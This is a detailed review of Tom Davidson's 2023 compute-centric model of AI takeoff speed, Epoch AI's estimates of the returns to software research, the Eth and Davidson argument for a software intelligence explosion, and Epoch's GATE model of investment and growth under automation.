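# Epoch AI and Tom Davidson's compute-centric model of AI takeoff, 2023 to 2026

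## 2023: Davidson's model and the part Epoch played in it

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from handling a modest share of human mental work to being able to handle all of it. Forecasters have long disagreed over whether this would take months, years or decades. A short takeoff would leave little warning, and little time for safety research on systems that are similar to dangerous ones but not yet dangerous. In 2023 Tom Davidson, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), published a model that uses the economics of growth to estimate how long takeoff would take. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, wrote the code, ran the simulations and built a public website for it. Epoch's researchers later measured one of the model's main parameters, disputed one of its conclusions and built a model of their own.

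In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) measures takeoff as the time between when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and when it could readily automate 100%. He weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could in principle do remotely or that happens in the brain, which includes a plumber diagnosing a leak but not turning the wrench. "Readily" means that automation would be profitable and that organisations could rearrange their work to suit it within a year if they made that a priority. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can perform about 100% of these tasks as well as a human professional. Automating the tasks also requires enough computing power to run as many copies of the AI as there are workers to replace.

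Davidson admits that the threshold of 20% of cognitive tasks is fairly arbitrary. A single success such as self-driving cars might account for 5%, and by 50% the economic upheaval might already have happened. AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks could add roughly $10 trillion a year to a world economy of about $100 trillion.

### Effective compute and the effective FLOP gap

The model extends Bio Anchors, an earlier forecast by Ajeya Cotra that estimated, partly from comparisons with the brain, how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI. Davidson keeps its central premise: some quantity of computation, perhaps an enormous one, would have sufficed to train AGI with the algorithms of 2020. Better algorithms then simply lower the bill. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on a computer, and one FLOP spent with 2025 algorithms might do the work of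 ten spent with 2020 ones. Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by this efficiency, which Davidson calls software. For the largest training run at any moment:

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on FLOP

Because the terms multiply, the growth rate of their product is the sum of their growth rates. The length of takeoff depends on how fast effective compute grows and on the effective FLOP gap, which is how many times more effective compute it takes to train AGI than to train AI that can perform 20% of cognitive tasks. Davidson's best guess for the gap is 10,000 times, or four orders of magnitude (OOMs, or factors of ten). He estimates that, with 2020 algorithms, it would take 10³² FLOP to train AI that can perform 20% of tasks and 10³⁶ FLOP to train AI that can perform all of them.

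Davidson acknowledges that the evidence for four OOMs is weak. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training computation as GPT-2, and a guess that two more jumps of that size would close the gap gives about five OOMs. In humans, a 10% larger brain is associated with about five extra IQ points, and a very speculative extrapolation from this gives one or two OOMs. The gap exceeds five OOMs if the hardest tasks require training on problems that take months rather than seconds to work through. Davidson considers anything from one to eight OOMs plausible.

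One reviewer of the draft, in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, considered this a severe weakness. The gap is between the tasks that are easiest for AI and those that are hardest for it, so progress within a single skill, such as the climb from amateur to master at Go, is weak evidence of its size. Several of Davidson's estimates are also lower bounds, so one should use the largest of them instead of the average. Both points are sound, and they suggest that the gap is wider than four orders of magnitude.

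### Three production functions and a feedback loop

The rest of the model works out the speed. Epoch's *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out its core, three production functions: one for goods and services, one for hardware research and one for software research. Each takes in capital, labour, effective compute, a level of automation and a general productivity term. All three have the CES form (constant elasticity of substitution), which in general reads:

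Y = (a₁X₁^ρ + a₂X₂^ρ + …)^(1/ρ)

Here Y is output, the X's are inputs, the a's are weights that sum to one, and the substitution parameter ρ sets how well one input can replace another. At ρ = 1 the inputs are interchangeable. As ρ approaches zero, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, a product of powers of the inputs. When ρ is below zero, a scarce input limits output however much the others grow. For example, if ρ = −0.5 and two inputs of equal weight both start at 1, output never rises above 4 when the first stays at 1 and the second grows without limit.

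Davidson's best guess for ρ is −0.5. Suppose AI takes over half of all tasks. People move to the other half and do twice as much of each, so if AI merely matches their old output on its own tasks, total output doubles. AI can far exceed that old output, since running many copies is cheap, but the human tasks increasingly limit total output. At ρ = −0.5, the extra AI work can raise the total by at most another factor of four. Automating a share x of tasks multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − x) and at most 1/(1 − x)³, so automating 20% multiplies it by between 1.25 and about 2, and automating 75% by between 4 and 64. The same formula applies to research. Output is also limited by the supply of machines and equipment, which do a fixed fraction of tasks that neither people nor AI can do. Davidson's "wild guess" is that with unlimited AGIs and no new capital, world output would rise about sixfold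 and hardware research about a hundredfold.

Each cycle of the simulation begins by computing the effective compute of the largest training run, which determines how many tasks AI can perform. The compute thresholds between 20% and 100% automation come from what Davidson, in the first part of the full *Takeoff speeds report*, calls a "pretty hacky" extrapolation. The model then checks whether there is enough computing power to run the necessary copies of the AI, and calculates output and research for the period. Research raises efficiency according to a semi-endogenous growth model, in which each further step of progress takes more effort. The next training run is larger, and the cycle repeats.

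Better software enters this loop twice, because it makes the largest training run more capable and also lets the same chips run more AI workers. In a simplified version of the software equation, which leaves out the bottlenecks, research input is

I = L^(1−f) × C^f

where L is the number of human researchers, C the effective compute that runs AI researchers and f the share of research tasks that AI performs. As f rises from 0 to 1, control of the growth rate passes from the slow-growing input to the fast-growing one. On Davidson's rough figures AI overtakes human hiring as the main source of growth in research input once f reaches about 25%, and somewhat later once the bottlenecks are back in.

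In the model, investment grows faster once AI can readily automate 6% of tasks, when the world "wakes up" to its value. The labour that goes into software research then grows by 25% a year instead of 20%, and inputs to hardware research by 17% instead of about 4%. The share of the world's AI chips used by the largest training run roughly triples each year until it reaches a cap. Davidson concedes that this threshold stands in for a proper account of why companies invest. In Epoch's results, on the website's *Monte Carlo analysis* page, the median year of waking up is 2036, which already looked late in 2023 because so much money was being invested in AI.

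### From eight years to three

Davidson first estimates takeoff with a toy model in which nobody uses AI to do research. Effective compute grows by about 0.7 OOMs a year at first, then by 0.4 once the largest training run's share of the world's chips stops growing. The growth in that share quickly provides one of the four OOMs, and the other three take about eight years. The full model includes bottlenecks that the toy model ignores. It gives a takeoff of about 12 years without automation and about five years with it.

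The last step replaces single best guesses with ranges. Epoch ran the model 10,000 times, drawing new parameter values each time, and the median takeoff was 2.9 years. This is shorter than five years for two reasons. Davidson discarded draws in which AI could already automate a noticeable part of the economy, which lowered the median gap from 4 OOMs to 3.3. Many draws also made AI research easier to automate than the rest of the economy, so research automation was already further along when the measured takeoff period began. A second set of runs used a median AGI training requirement of 10³¹ FLOP, because many people thought 10³⁶ was too high.

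| Percentile | Takeoff in years, AGI at about 10³⁶ FLOP | Takeoff in years, AGI at about 10³¹ FLOP | Davidson's own view, in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 20th | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 50th | 2.9 | 1.7 | 3 |
| 80th | 7.6 | 3.9 | 10 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 6.1 | 20 |

The simulated figures cover only runs that reach full automation before 2100, which make up 89% of runs in the main analysis. The median year in which AI could automate everything is 2043 in the main analysis and 2033 with the lower requirement. Bio Anchors had a median of 2053 with the same distribution of training requirements as the main analysis, so the ten-year difference comes from heavier spending and AI's help with research.

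Epoch's *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a different median AGI date, 2045, and a different median takeoff length, 3.6 years. The results page on the same website agrees with Davidson's report, so the description probably preserves an earlier run, although neither page explains the difference. The documentation may span several versions, since the code repository also differs from Davidson's account. Its instructions treat the low and high settings of each parameter as the 5th and 95th percentiles, whereas Davidson describes draws that always stay between the two settings.

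With the difficulty of AGI held fixed, a wider gap makes takeoff slower but brings AGI sooner, because AI that can help with research arrives earlier. In a LessWrong post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson estimates that narrowing the gap delays AGI by three years for every two years it cuts from takeoff. This assumes that only the gap changes. In reality, whatever slowed takeoff, such as trouble fitting AI into workplaces, might well delay AGI too.

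### The software assumptions

Davidson ranked the parameters by how much takeoff speed changes when each moves from its cautious to its aggressive setting. The training requirement for AGI came first and the effective FLOP gap second. The penalty for parallel work came third; because of this penalty, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the pace of research. The returns to software research came fourth, ahead of the relative ease of automating AI research and the strength of the bottleneck from unautomated tasks.

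These returns, written r, are the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Davidson uses about 5 for hardware and 1.25 for software. The *Takeoff speeds report* derives the software value from progress on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. OpenAI had estimated that algorithmic efficiency on ImageNet doubled every 16 months, a rate of 52% a year. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch had estimated that spending on computer vision research grew by about 20% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives roughly 2.5. Davidson then halved the result, following Cotra, who had argued that researchers get quick feedback on ImageNet and would make slower progress towards something nobody has built. With the same caution, he assumed that software for AGI was doubling in efficiency every 2.5 years, when most measured fields showed a doubling every one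 to two years.

The default value of r therefore combines a well-documented trend, a shaky estimate of spending and a judgment call to halve the result. Returning r to 2.5 would bring AGI about three years closer and speed up takeoff. The simulations use values of r from 0.8 to 5, which fall on both sides of a threshold.

The threshold is r = 1, assuming AI does all the software research on a fixed stock of chips. Suppose 1,000 AI researchers take a year to double the cumulative research input. Software efficiency grows by a factor of 2^r in that year, so the same chips can then run 2^r times as many researchers. The next doubling takes twice as much work. If r is 1.25, about 2,380 researchers finish it in about ten months, and each later doubling is faster still. If r is 0.8, about 1,740 researchers need nearly 14 months, and progress slows down. The parallel-work penalty barely changes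 the conclusion, because past data determine the product of r and the penalty, which is what must exceed one.

Progress that speeds up in this way without new chips is called a software intelligence explosion, or in Davidson's words a "software-only singularity". Davidson thought one was more likely than not once AGI exists, and expected it to continue until the total cognitive output of AI had grown by several orders of magnitude. He supports the starting speed with a rough calculation in the full report. By the time of AGI, doubling software might take four million researcher-years, a hundred times as many as in 2023. A developer that had trained AGI with 10³² FLOP over four months could run 100 million copies on a tenth of the same computing power. Dividing the researcher-years by the number of copies gives about two weeks for the first doubling, which Davidson rounds up to a month. Such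 fast software progress is the main reason for expecting less than a year between AGI and superintelligence, meaning AI that very significantly surpasses humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

Davidson said this could fail if software progress had become so much harder by then that r had dropped below one, or if researchers had to wait for expensive experiments or for training runs that last months. In the 2023 summary, the model accounts for experiments by treating physical compute as an input to software research, like laboratories and machines in other fields, so a limited supply of it can hold back progress. The *Takeoff speeds report* is inconsistent on this point. One passage assigns a constant fraction of software tasks to physical compute, but Davidson writes in a footnote that the simulation "omits bottlenecks from computational experiments". The reviewer of the draft also wanted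 experiments in the model, so Davidson may have added them late and left the footnote in place. How much a fixed supply of chips would limit software progress became the central dispute of 2025 and 2026.

### Epoch's part

According to Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, the group coded the model, ran the simulation experiments and built the website. Visitors to the site's "playground" can enter their own parameter values and see how the results change. The site also has a mathematical description that Epoch wrote, and four reports on the two sets of simulations, the ranking of parameters and a comparison of scenarios. The code is public in Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model* repository, with a notice that it is work in progress and needs cleaning up.

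Epoch describes Davidson as the model's developer, and the simulations on the *Monte Carlo analysis* page drew their parameters "according to Tom Davidson's beliefs". In the acknowledgements, Davidson credits Carl Shulman with many of the core ideas and thanks Jaime Sevilla, Eduardo Infante Roldán and others at Epoch for the code, the playground and many suggestions. He lists Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, the Epoch researchers who later argued against a software intelligence explosion, among the many people who gave feedback. Epoch's work on the model therefore did not commit the group to its conclusions.

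### Limits and reception

Davidson listed the model's limitations at length. It assumes no delay between developing an AI and deploying it, and it assumes that workers whose tasks disappear move to new ones at once. It omits data and training environments as inputs. It also assumes that capabilities improve smoothly with effort, although Davidson put the chance of a large, sudden jump around the human level at about 6%. The table's last column reflects these doubts, with a higher chance of a takeoff under one year because of possible jumps, and a longer takeoff in most other cases because of friction.

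The reviewer called the report close to the best this kind of analysis can do, and compared it to forecasting the industrial revolution from 1750. Some of the reviewer's criticisms were more fundamental than the ones Davidson listed himself. The model multiplies hardware by software, which assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of computation at every scale. Published comparisons of two neural network designs, the older LSTM and the transformer, showed the saving growing with scale, which would make software progress worth much more in huge future training runs. The reviewer also asked Davidson to test the model against the past, for instance by starting it in 2012 and checking its forecast of the following decade.

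Readers on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, welcomed the model because it was explicit enough to argue with. A later reviewer, commenting on Davidson's post, called it "still (unfortunately) the world's best model of AGI takeoff". The sharpest disagreement was over the training requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP, which some commenters thought was several orders of magnitude too high. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had helped to write the post, lowered it to 3 × 10²⁹, cut the gap to two orders of magnitude, and put the software returns back to 2.5 because he thought the higher value fitted the evidence better. With those settings, the model reached its singularity in mid-2028.

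## 2024 to early 2025: Epoch measures the returns to software research

In 2023 the case for a software intelligence explosion depended on a value of r that Davidson calculated by dividing one growth rate by another and halving the result. In 2024 three Epoch researchers, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, tried to measure r with better statistics. *Estimating Idea Production* compares methods for estimating how research effort turns into progress, and applies them to a chess engine, four other kinds of software and the US economy. Epoch AI's companion post, *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, discusses what the results mean for AI.

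### Why the threshold is one

Both texts use a law of motion that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ

The left side is the growth rate of A, software efficiency. E is the research effort at that moment and θ is a constant. The exponent β sets how much harder progress becomes as software improves. If β = 1, software that is twice as efficient improves half as fast for the same effort. The exponent λ is the parallel-work penalty. If λ = 0.5, quadrupling the number of researchers only doubles the pace.

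The returns to software research are r = λ/β. When efficiency (A) and effort (E) both grow exponentially, the growth rate on the left side of the equation is constant, so the right side must be constant too. That requires β times the growth rate of A to equal λ times the growth rate of E, so efficiency doubles r times for each doubling of effort. Under steady exponential growth, cumulative effort doubles as often as current effort, so r matches the definition in Davidson's model.

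If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, c, research effort rises in proportion to efficiency, so E = cA. Substituting this into the law of motion gives:

growth rate of A = θ × c^λ × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, so that r exceeds one, the growth rate rises as the software improves. Under the equation, A then reaches infinity in a finite time, so the equation must stop being accurate at some point. If r is below one, the growth rate falls as the software improves. A larger stock of chips raises the growth rate but does not change whether it rises or falls over time.

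With λ = 1, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. At r = 0.83 that is about 15% longer, so if the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes nearly 14 and the third nearly 16. At r = 1.4 each doubling takes about 18% less time, so after the same 12-month start, the second takes just under 10 months and the third about 8. At that rate, any number of doublings would fit within six years of the start.

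The general multiplier is 2^(β−λ), so a smaller λ with the same r makes both the acceleration and the slowdown gentler. Researchers estimate λ from fields where human effort grew gradually, but automation could add millions of researchers quickly. In a July 2026 report summarised in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Phil Trammell warns that the difficulty of dividing, coordinating and recombining so much work could cap progress.

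### Chess and the other fields

The best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine whose developers test proposed changes on a shared network of computers. Erdil and colleagues used the number of tests completed per day as the research input. They measured output by converting each version's gain in Elo, the rating scale for chess strength, into the extra computation that would have produced the same gain. A gain of about 99 Elo points equals a doubling of computation. This gave them 255 measurements over roughly a decade, including a large jump in 2020, when Stockfish adopted a small neural network to evaluate positions.

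They fitted a version of the law of motion that allows for random fluctuations and sudden jumps. The best fit was λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48, which makes r about 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. This is only slightly more than one standard error below the threshold of one, so an r above one is still consistent with the data. With these values of λ and β, each doubling would take only 6% longer than the last.

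Davidson's method of dividing growth rates gives a very different answer. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, a ratio of 2.4. The method works once efficiency is growing at the steady rate that growth in effort can sustain, but it can fail badly before then. For example, if the number of tests had stayed constant, Stockfish would still have improved, and the ratio would have been infinite.

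The chess data provide fairly good statistical evidence that more tests bring faster progress (p = 0.004), but the developers may also have run more tests when they had promising ideas. Each test is an experiment that uses computing power, so the estimate measures the returns to experiments at least as much as the returns to researchers' thinking. On a fixed stock of chips, AI could multiply the thinking more easily than the experiments.

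For the other four fields, the researchers had only an average rate of progress over several years. They counted how many people published on each subject and used Bayesian inference, which starts from a range of plausible values and narrows it using the data. Their wide starting range put 90% of the probability for r between 0.03 and 37.5, and a single growth rate per field narrowed it to the ranges below. SAT solvers are programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, and linear programming finds the best solution under linear constraints.

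| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Period | Median r | 90% range | Simple ratio of growth rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 2012–2022 | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 2015–2019 | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers | 2 years | 1997–2018 | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1998–2018 | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 | 1.51 |

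The whole range lies above one only for SAT solvers, whose growth rate is the least well supported of the four. The researchers inferred it from the usual two-year doubling time for hardware and a sentence in another paper's abstract saying that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware. They also had only one observation per field, so they could not test whether the law of motion fits.

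Returns in the wider economy appear much lower. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues had estimated an r of about 0.32 for US productivity as a whole, and Erdil and colleagues got about 0.25 from the same data. This last estimate is uncertain, because productivity and the number of researchers rose so closely together from 1948 to 2014 that it is hard to tell from the data whether research effort had any effect.

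Epoch AI gave the chess estimate the most weight because it had the best data, and called it weak evidence against an explosion. The estimates for the other fields still made an r above one "very plausible". The threshold does not apply exactly to all of them, because it concerns how much compute an AI system needs to run, whereas the computer vision data measure how much compute it needs for training, and the reinforcement learning data measure how much experience it needs to learn.

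Epoch's main reason for caution was that hardware and software have historically improved at similarly rapid rates. Better hardware may have allowed researchers to explore more complex algorithms, some of which made software more efficient. If so, part of the progress that the estimates attribute to researchers came from better chips, and that part would not continue if the stock of chips stopped growing. Progress may also depend on experiments that need almost as much compute even with better software. Epoch concluded that the data were consistent with an explosion but not strong evidence for one. It still thought growth would probably accelerate if AI automates research while the stock of chips grows, because research effort would then rise faster than software efficiency.

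### Eth and Davidson use the same estimates

By March 2025 Davidson was publishing with Forethought, another research organisation. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he wrote with Daniel Eth, uses Epoch's estimates to argue that such an explosion is plausible. Eth and Davidson gave most weight to the computer vision estimate because computer vision relies on deep learning, the technique behind language models. SAT solvers and linear programming typically do not use deep learning, and Eth and Davidson said the same of the chess engine. The reinforcement learning estimate does involve deep learning, but it measures savings in data instead of computation.

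Eth and Davidson were only partly right about chess, since the largest jump in Stockfish's record came from a neural network, but a chess engine is still a poor stand-in for a language model. Epoch preferred chess because it had the best data, while Eth and Davidson preferred computer vision because it is most like modern AI. Both preferences are reasonable, and the two estimates are compatible because the range for computer vision includes the chess value.

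Eth and Davidson also responded to the problem that the vision data concern training. In OpenAI's image recognition data, the efficiency of running the systems doubled every 15 months, almost the same rate as for training, so r is probably similar for both. Cheaper training also lets developers build larger and more capable systems for the same money. Eth and Davidson mention a preliminary internal analysis by Epoch in which r for language models was at least as high as for vision.

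Their r counts improvements in capability as well as efficiency. A capability improvement counts as a doubling of software if it helps AI research as much as running twice as many copies would. Since the vision data leave out most such improvements, Eth and Davidson raised their estimate by a factor of perhaps two. They raised it again, by up to a factor of two, to account for techniques such as fine-tuning and scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools or work through a task in steps), whose gains multiply those from better training algorithms. Their best guess for r became roughly 1 to 4.

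They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2, because fixed hardware would limit experiments and deprive researchers of the easy improvements that each new scale of hardware makes possible. In a footnote they put the probability of an explosion at 30% to 60%, assuming that hardware stays fixed and people do not intervene. The adjustments are largely guesses, and they matter more than the choice between the chess and vision estimates, because the two upward adjustments could quadruple r while the estimates differ only by a factor of 1.7.

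Progress could still be fast with r below one. In the report's example, the first doubling after full automation takes a month. With r = 0.7, software still improves about 30-fold in the first year before slowing down. With r = 3, the second doubling takes 19 days, the third 12 and the fourth less than 8.

Each new generation of AI might also need months of training. Eth and Davidson expected this to delay an explosion instead of preventing it, because better algorithms can shorten the training. If the first run takes two months and each run takes three-quarters as long as the one before, any number of runs fits into eight months. But shortening the runs uses up some of the efficiency gains, and Eth and Davidson concede that the rest might not keep r above one.

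The assumption that r stays constant is uncertain. Eth and Davidson support it with experience curves, in which a product's cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. They accept that this evidence is indirect and that r must eventually fall to zero as software approaches physical limits, but they see no reason to think those limits lie just above the level of the first AI that can automate AI research.

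### The 2023 settings in hindsight

Davidson's 1.25 is comparable in principle with Epoch's r, because a ratio of growth rates already includes the penalty for parallel work and so estimates λ/β. It falls between Epoch's estimates for chess and computer vision, but partly by luck. Davidson got 1.25 by halving his ratio of 2.5 for computer vision, while Epoch's ratio for the same field was 1.45.

The two ratios differ because they use different figures for both output and input. The efficiency figure that Davidson took from OpenAI doubled every 16 months, while Epoch's doubled every 9. Davidson measured input by spending, which doubled roughly every three and a half years. Epoch used the number of authors, which its ratio implies doubled about every 13 months. Combining Epoch's efficiency figure with Davidson's spending would give an r of about 4.6, while combining Davidson's efficiency figure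 with Epoch's author count would give about 0.8. Erdil and colleagues warn that in a young field, a narrow measure of effort can grow far faster than a broad one because it starts from a lower base.

The other software setting from 2023, a doubling time of 2.5 years, or a 1.3-fold improvement a year, now looks much too slow. Epoch AI's 2024 study *Algorithmic progress in language models* found that the computation needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, which is a threefold improvement a year. The study notes that this estimate covers only pre-training, the first and longest phase of training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares the estimate with two others, six months from a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and seven and a half months from an analysis of falling prices.

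Newer estimates vary more. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at how quickly the computation needed to match an existing capability fell between 2023 and 2025, with post-training included. Anson Ho reviewed the literature in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) and made a best guess of tenfold a year. Gundlach held the data and model size fixed in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* and got a much lower figure.

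| Estimate | Improvement per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's 2023 setting | 1.3× | 30 months |
| Gundlach, data and model size fixed | 1.6× | 18 months |
| Epoch AI, pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3× | 8 months |
| Forethought, training and running language models | 4× | 6 months |
| Epoch AI (Ho), all training | 10× (80% interval 2× to 50×) | 3.6 months |
| MIRI, matching existing capabilities | 16× to 60× | 2 to 3 months |

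Even the lowest measured rate is faster than Davidson's deliberately cautious setting. But the high estimates depend on strong assumptions. Ho reports that his 2024 study assumed every company had equally good software at any given time, and that dropping this assumption could slow the estimated growth rate by up to a factor of nine. With updated data, the 95% interval around the study's estimate of threefold growth a year runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

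Faster software progress implies a higher r if research effort grew no faster than people had thought. Ho expects the move from threefold to tenfold progress a year to raise estimates of r severalfold. But r depends on the number of doublings, and tenfold growth contains 2.1 times as many doublings as threefold growth, so the estimates would only roughly double.

It is also unclear how much of this progress came from research. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They tested the main innovations by removing them from small models, and surveyed published results for others. Together, these innovations explained less than a 100-fold gain at small scale. Much of the remainder seems to come from a few innovations that save more computation in larger training runs,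 as the reviewer of Davidson's 2023 draft had suspected.

In the experiments that Ho describes, a modern transformer was about 6 times as efficient as an older LSTM network at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. The figures for the largest models extrapolate these results across five orders of magnitude, so they are uncertain. If they are roughly right, much of the measured software progress came from larger training runs, and estimates of r that assume all of it came from researchers are too high.

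## March 2025: Epoch builds its own model, GATE

The 2023 model relied on assumed growth rates for investment, which Davidson called "hacky". In March 2025 Epoch published GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model), in which investment depends on how much automation is worth. Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues (2025) describe it as an integrated assessment model, a type familiar from climate economics that simulates a technical process and the economy together. GATE keeps Davidson's effective compute and effective FLOP gap, but replaces his growth rates with a planner who decides how much to invest.

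### The three modules

The AI development module turns money into effective compute. The money can buy chips, research into better chips or research into better software. Better software improves every existing chip at once, while better hardware only improves new ones. About 30% of chips wear out or become obsolete each year.

Buying chips in a hurry costs more, because factories and their suppliers take years to expand. If x is the computing power added in a year as a share of the existing stock, the default settings give:

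cost ÷ normal price = ((1 + 2x)⁴ − 1) / 8x

Under this formula, which Davidson's model lacks, adding 10% to the stock costs about 1.3 times the normal price, adding 50% costs 3.75 times, and adding 100% costs ten times.

The automation module divides effective compute between training AI systems and running them (inference). The share of tasks that AI can perform stays at 10% until effective compute reaches a threshold, then rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute until it reaches 100%. Running a system for longer can make up for less training, with 100 times the inference replacing a tenfold increase in training. Davidson used the same rate as an example and estimated that this trade-off brings AGI about five years closer. In GATE, extra inference can replace at most a 300-fold increase in training.

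Inference compute also supplies "digital workers", each of which does as much work on a task as one person. A digital worker needs 10¹⁵ FLOP a year for the easiest tasks and 10²⁴ for the hardest.

The macroeconomic module uses a CES function to combine human and digital workers across all tasks into a total labour input, which it then combines with ordinary capital to give world output. By default, people move immediately from automated tasks to the remaining ones. The substitution parameter is −0.65, so the remaining human tasks limit output slightly more than in Davidson's model. Automating half of all tasks can multiply the total labour input by at most 5.8, compared with 8 at Davidson's setting.

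Each year the planner splits output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips, hardware research and software research, and splits compute between training and inference. It aims to maximise people's lifetime well-being from consumption, discounting future well-being by 5% a year. In the default version, the planner knows in advance how much compute it takes to automate each task. The program starts from a guess at the best plan for the coming decades and improves it step by step.

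| | 2023 model | GATE |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | Assumed growth rates, faster after "wake-up" | Chosen by the planner |
| Training and inference compute | Assumed shares, which rise to caps | Split by the planner |
| Effective compute to train AGI | 10³⁶ FLOP, with 2020 algorithms | 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP, with 2025 algorithms |
| Effective FLOP gap | 4 OOMs, from 20% of tasks | About 6 OOMs, from 10% of tasks |
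| Room to improve software | About 12 OOMs, from a comparison with the brain | 4 OOMs |
| Inputs to research | People, capital and AI | Money |

GATE takes its training requirement from Bio Anchors, which estimated it for the algorithms of 2020, but GATE counts software progress only from the start of 2025. At a threefold improvement a year, leaving out those five years makes the requirement effectively more than 100 times higher than the Bio Anchors estimate.

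GATE also limits how far software can improve, and the speed of progress is proportional to the orders of magnitude left before that limit. The *GATE* paper calls the limit highly speculative, and gives it as 10,000-fold in a table and 100,000-fold in the text. With a 10,000-fold limit, software progress runs at half the speed it would otherwise have after a hundredfold improvement. Even if longer running time contributes as much as it can, full automation under that limit requires a training run of about 10³⁰ physical FLOP, 20,000 times the largest run at the start of the simulation. The paper cites work by Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph in which delays in moving data between chips severely limit training somewhere between 10²⁸ and 10³¹ FLOP. GATE ignores these delays, so its default path may rely on a training run that nobody could carry out.

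### Money does the research

In Davidson's model, AI systems do research alongside people. GATE has only one input to research, the amount of money spent on it. With the default values, and before the slowdown near the limit, the equation for software is:

growth rate of S = θ × S^(−0.32) × (research spending)^0.14

Here S is software efficiency and θ is a constant. AI labour therefore speeds up research only indirectly, by raising world output, which lets the planner spend more on research. The paper defends this as a simplification and argues that money becomes a better measure of research input as AI replaces human researchers.

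The exponents come from earlier estimates of the returns to research. The paper attributes the software figure, 1.25, to Epoch's 2024 study and the hardware figure, 5.2, to Davidson. It combines them with the parallel-work penalty of about 0.4 from the chess data, then multiplies the penalty by 0.35 because research labour grows less than proportionally with spending. As a result, a doubling of research spending sustains only 0.44 doublings of software efficiency and 1.8 doublings of hardware efficiency. Davidson had already estimated the hardware figure from spending, so the factor of 0.35 may count the same effect twice.

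Such low returns make software progress hard to speed up. To double the growth rate of software efficiency from a given level, the planner must spend about 140 times as much, or roughly $700 billion a year instead of the initial $5 billion. Even if research spending grew at the same rate as software efficiency, progress would slow, because 0.14 is smaller than 0.32.

A software intelligence explosion is therefore almost impossible in GATE. In a June 2025 follow-up, *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho note that software in the model could improve by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grew by something like 1,000% a year. This isn't evidence against such an explosion in reality, because GATE leaves out the mechanism that would cause it.

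### Results

Epoch AI's announcement of *GATE* (2025) gave the model's main results. Investment in computing may exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times the level of early 2025. Most of this spending comes before AI produces much of value, because the model's planner is paying for future automation. Even with modest returns to research, the world can build enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. During automation, the economy grows at 2 to 20 times its historical rate of about 3% a year, or 6% to 60%.

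In the default run, the planner immediately devotes 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, to AI. Epoch called this unrealistic. It results partly from the model's assumption that AI can replace people in every task without robots or other equipment. GATE also leaves out technological progress outside AI, which would make growth even faster. Epoch advised readers to treat the results as a qualitative description. It adds in its documentation that the results are not its own forecasts, and that some surprising ones may be errors in the search for the best plan. Users can check for such errors by changing the settings slightly.

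Ho and Potlogea, an economist at the University of Edinburgh, examined the results more closely in the June follow-up. They were surprised by how little automation it took to speed up growth. In the default run, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% a year when AI has automated between 50% and 70%. The run also shows the economy growing by 23% in 2027, which they considered extremely unlikely.

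They then turned on three optional features that restrain the model:

- The planner undervalues research, as a company would if competitors shared the benefits.
- The planner thinks there is a 50% chance that AI can never automate more than 30% of tasks.
- Workers who lose their tasks to AI never move to other tasks.

With all three, the economy still grows by 12% a year once AI has automated 40% of tasks, and by more than 30% around full automation. This is good evidence that fast growth does not depend on a single favourable setting. But every version assumes that full automation is possible and that enough compute will achieve it, and a sceptic about explosive growth would probably dispute that first.

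### The $25 trillion puzzle

Potlogea and Ho put the optimal investment in AI for 2025 at $25 trillion, or 24% of world output, somewhat above the figure in the March announcement. They reason that workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so if full automation is worth at least that much annually, having it six months sooner is worth about $25 trillion.

Undervaluing research barely changes the initial investment, because it lowers the expected return on research but not on chips. Adding doubt about full automation cuts investment to about 15% of output, which is still more than $16 trillion.

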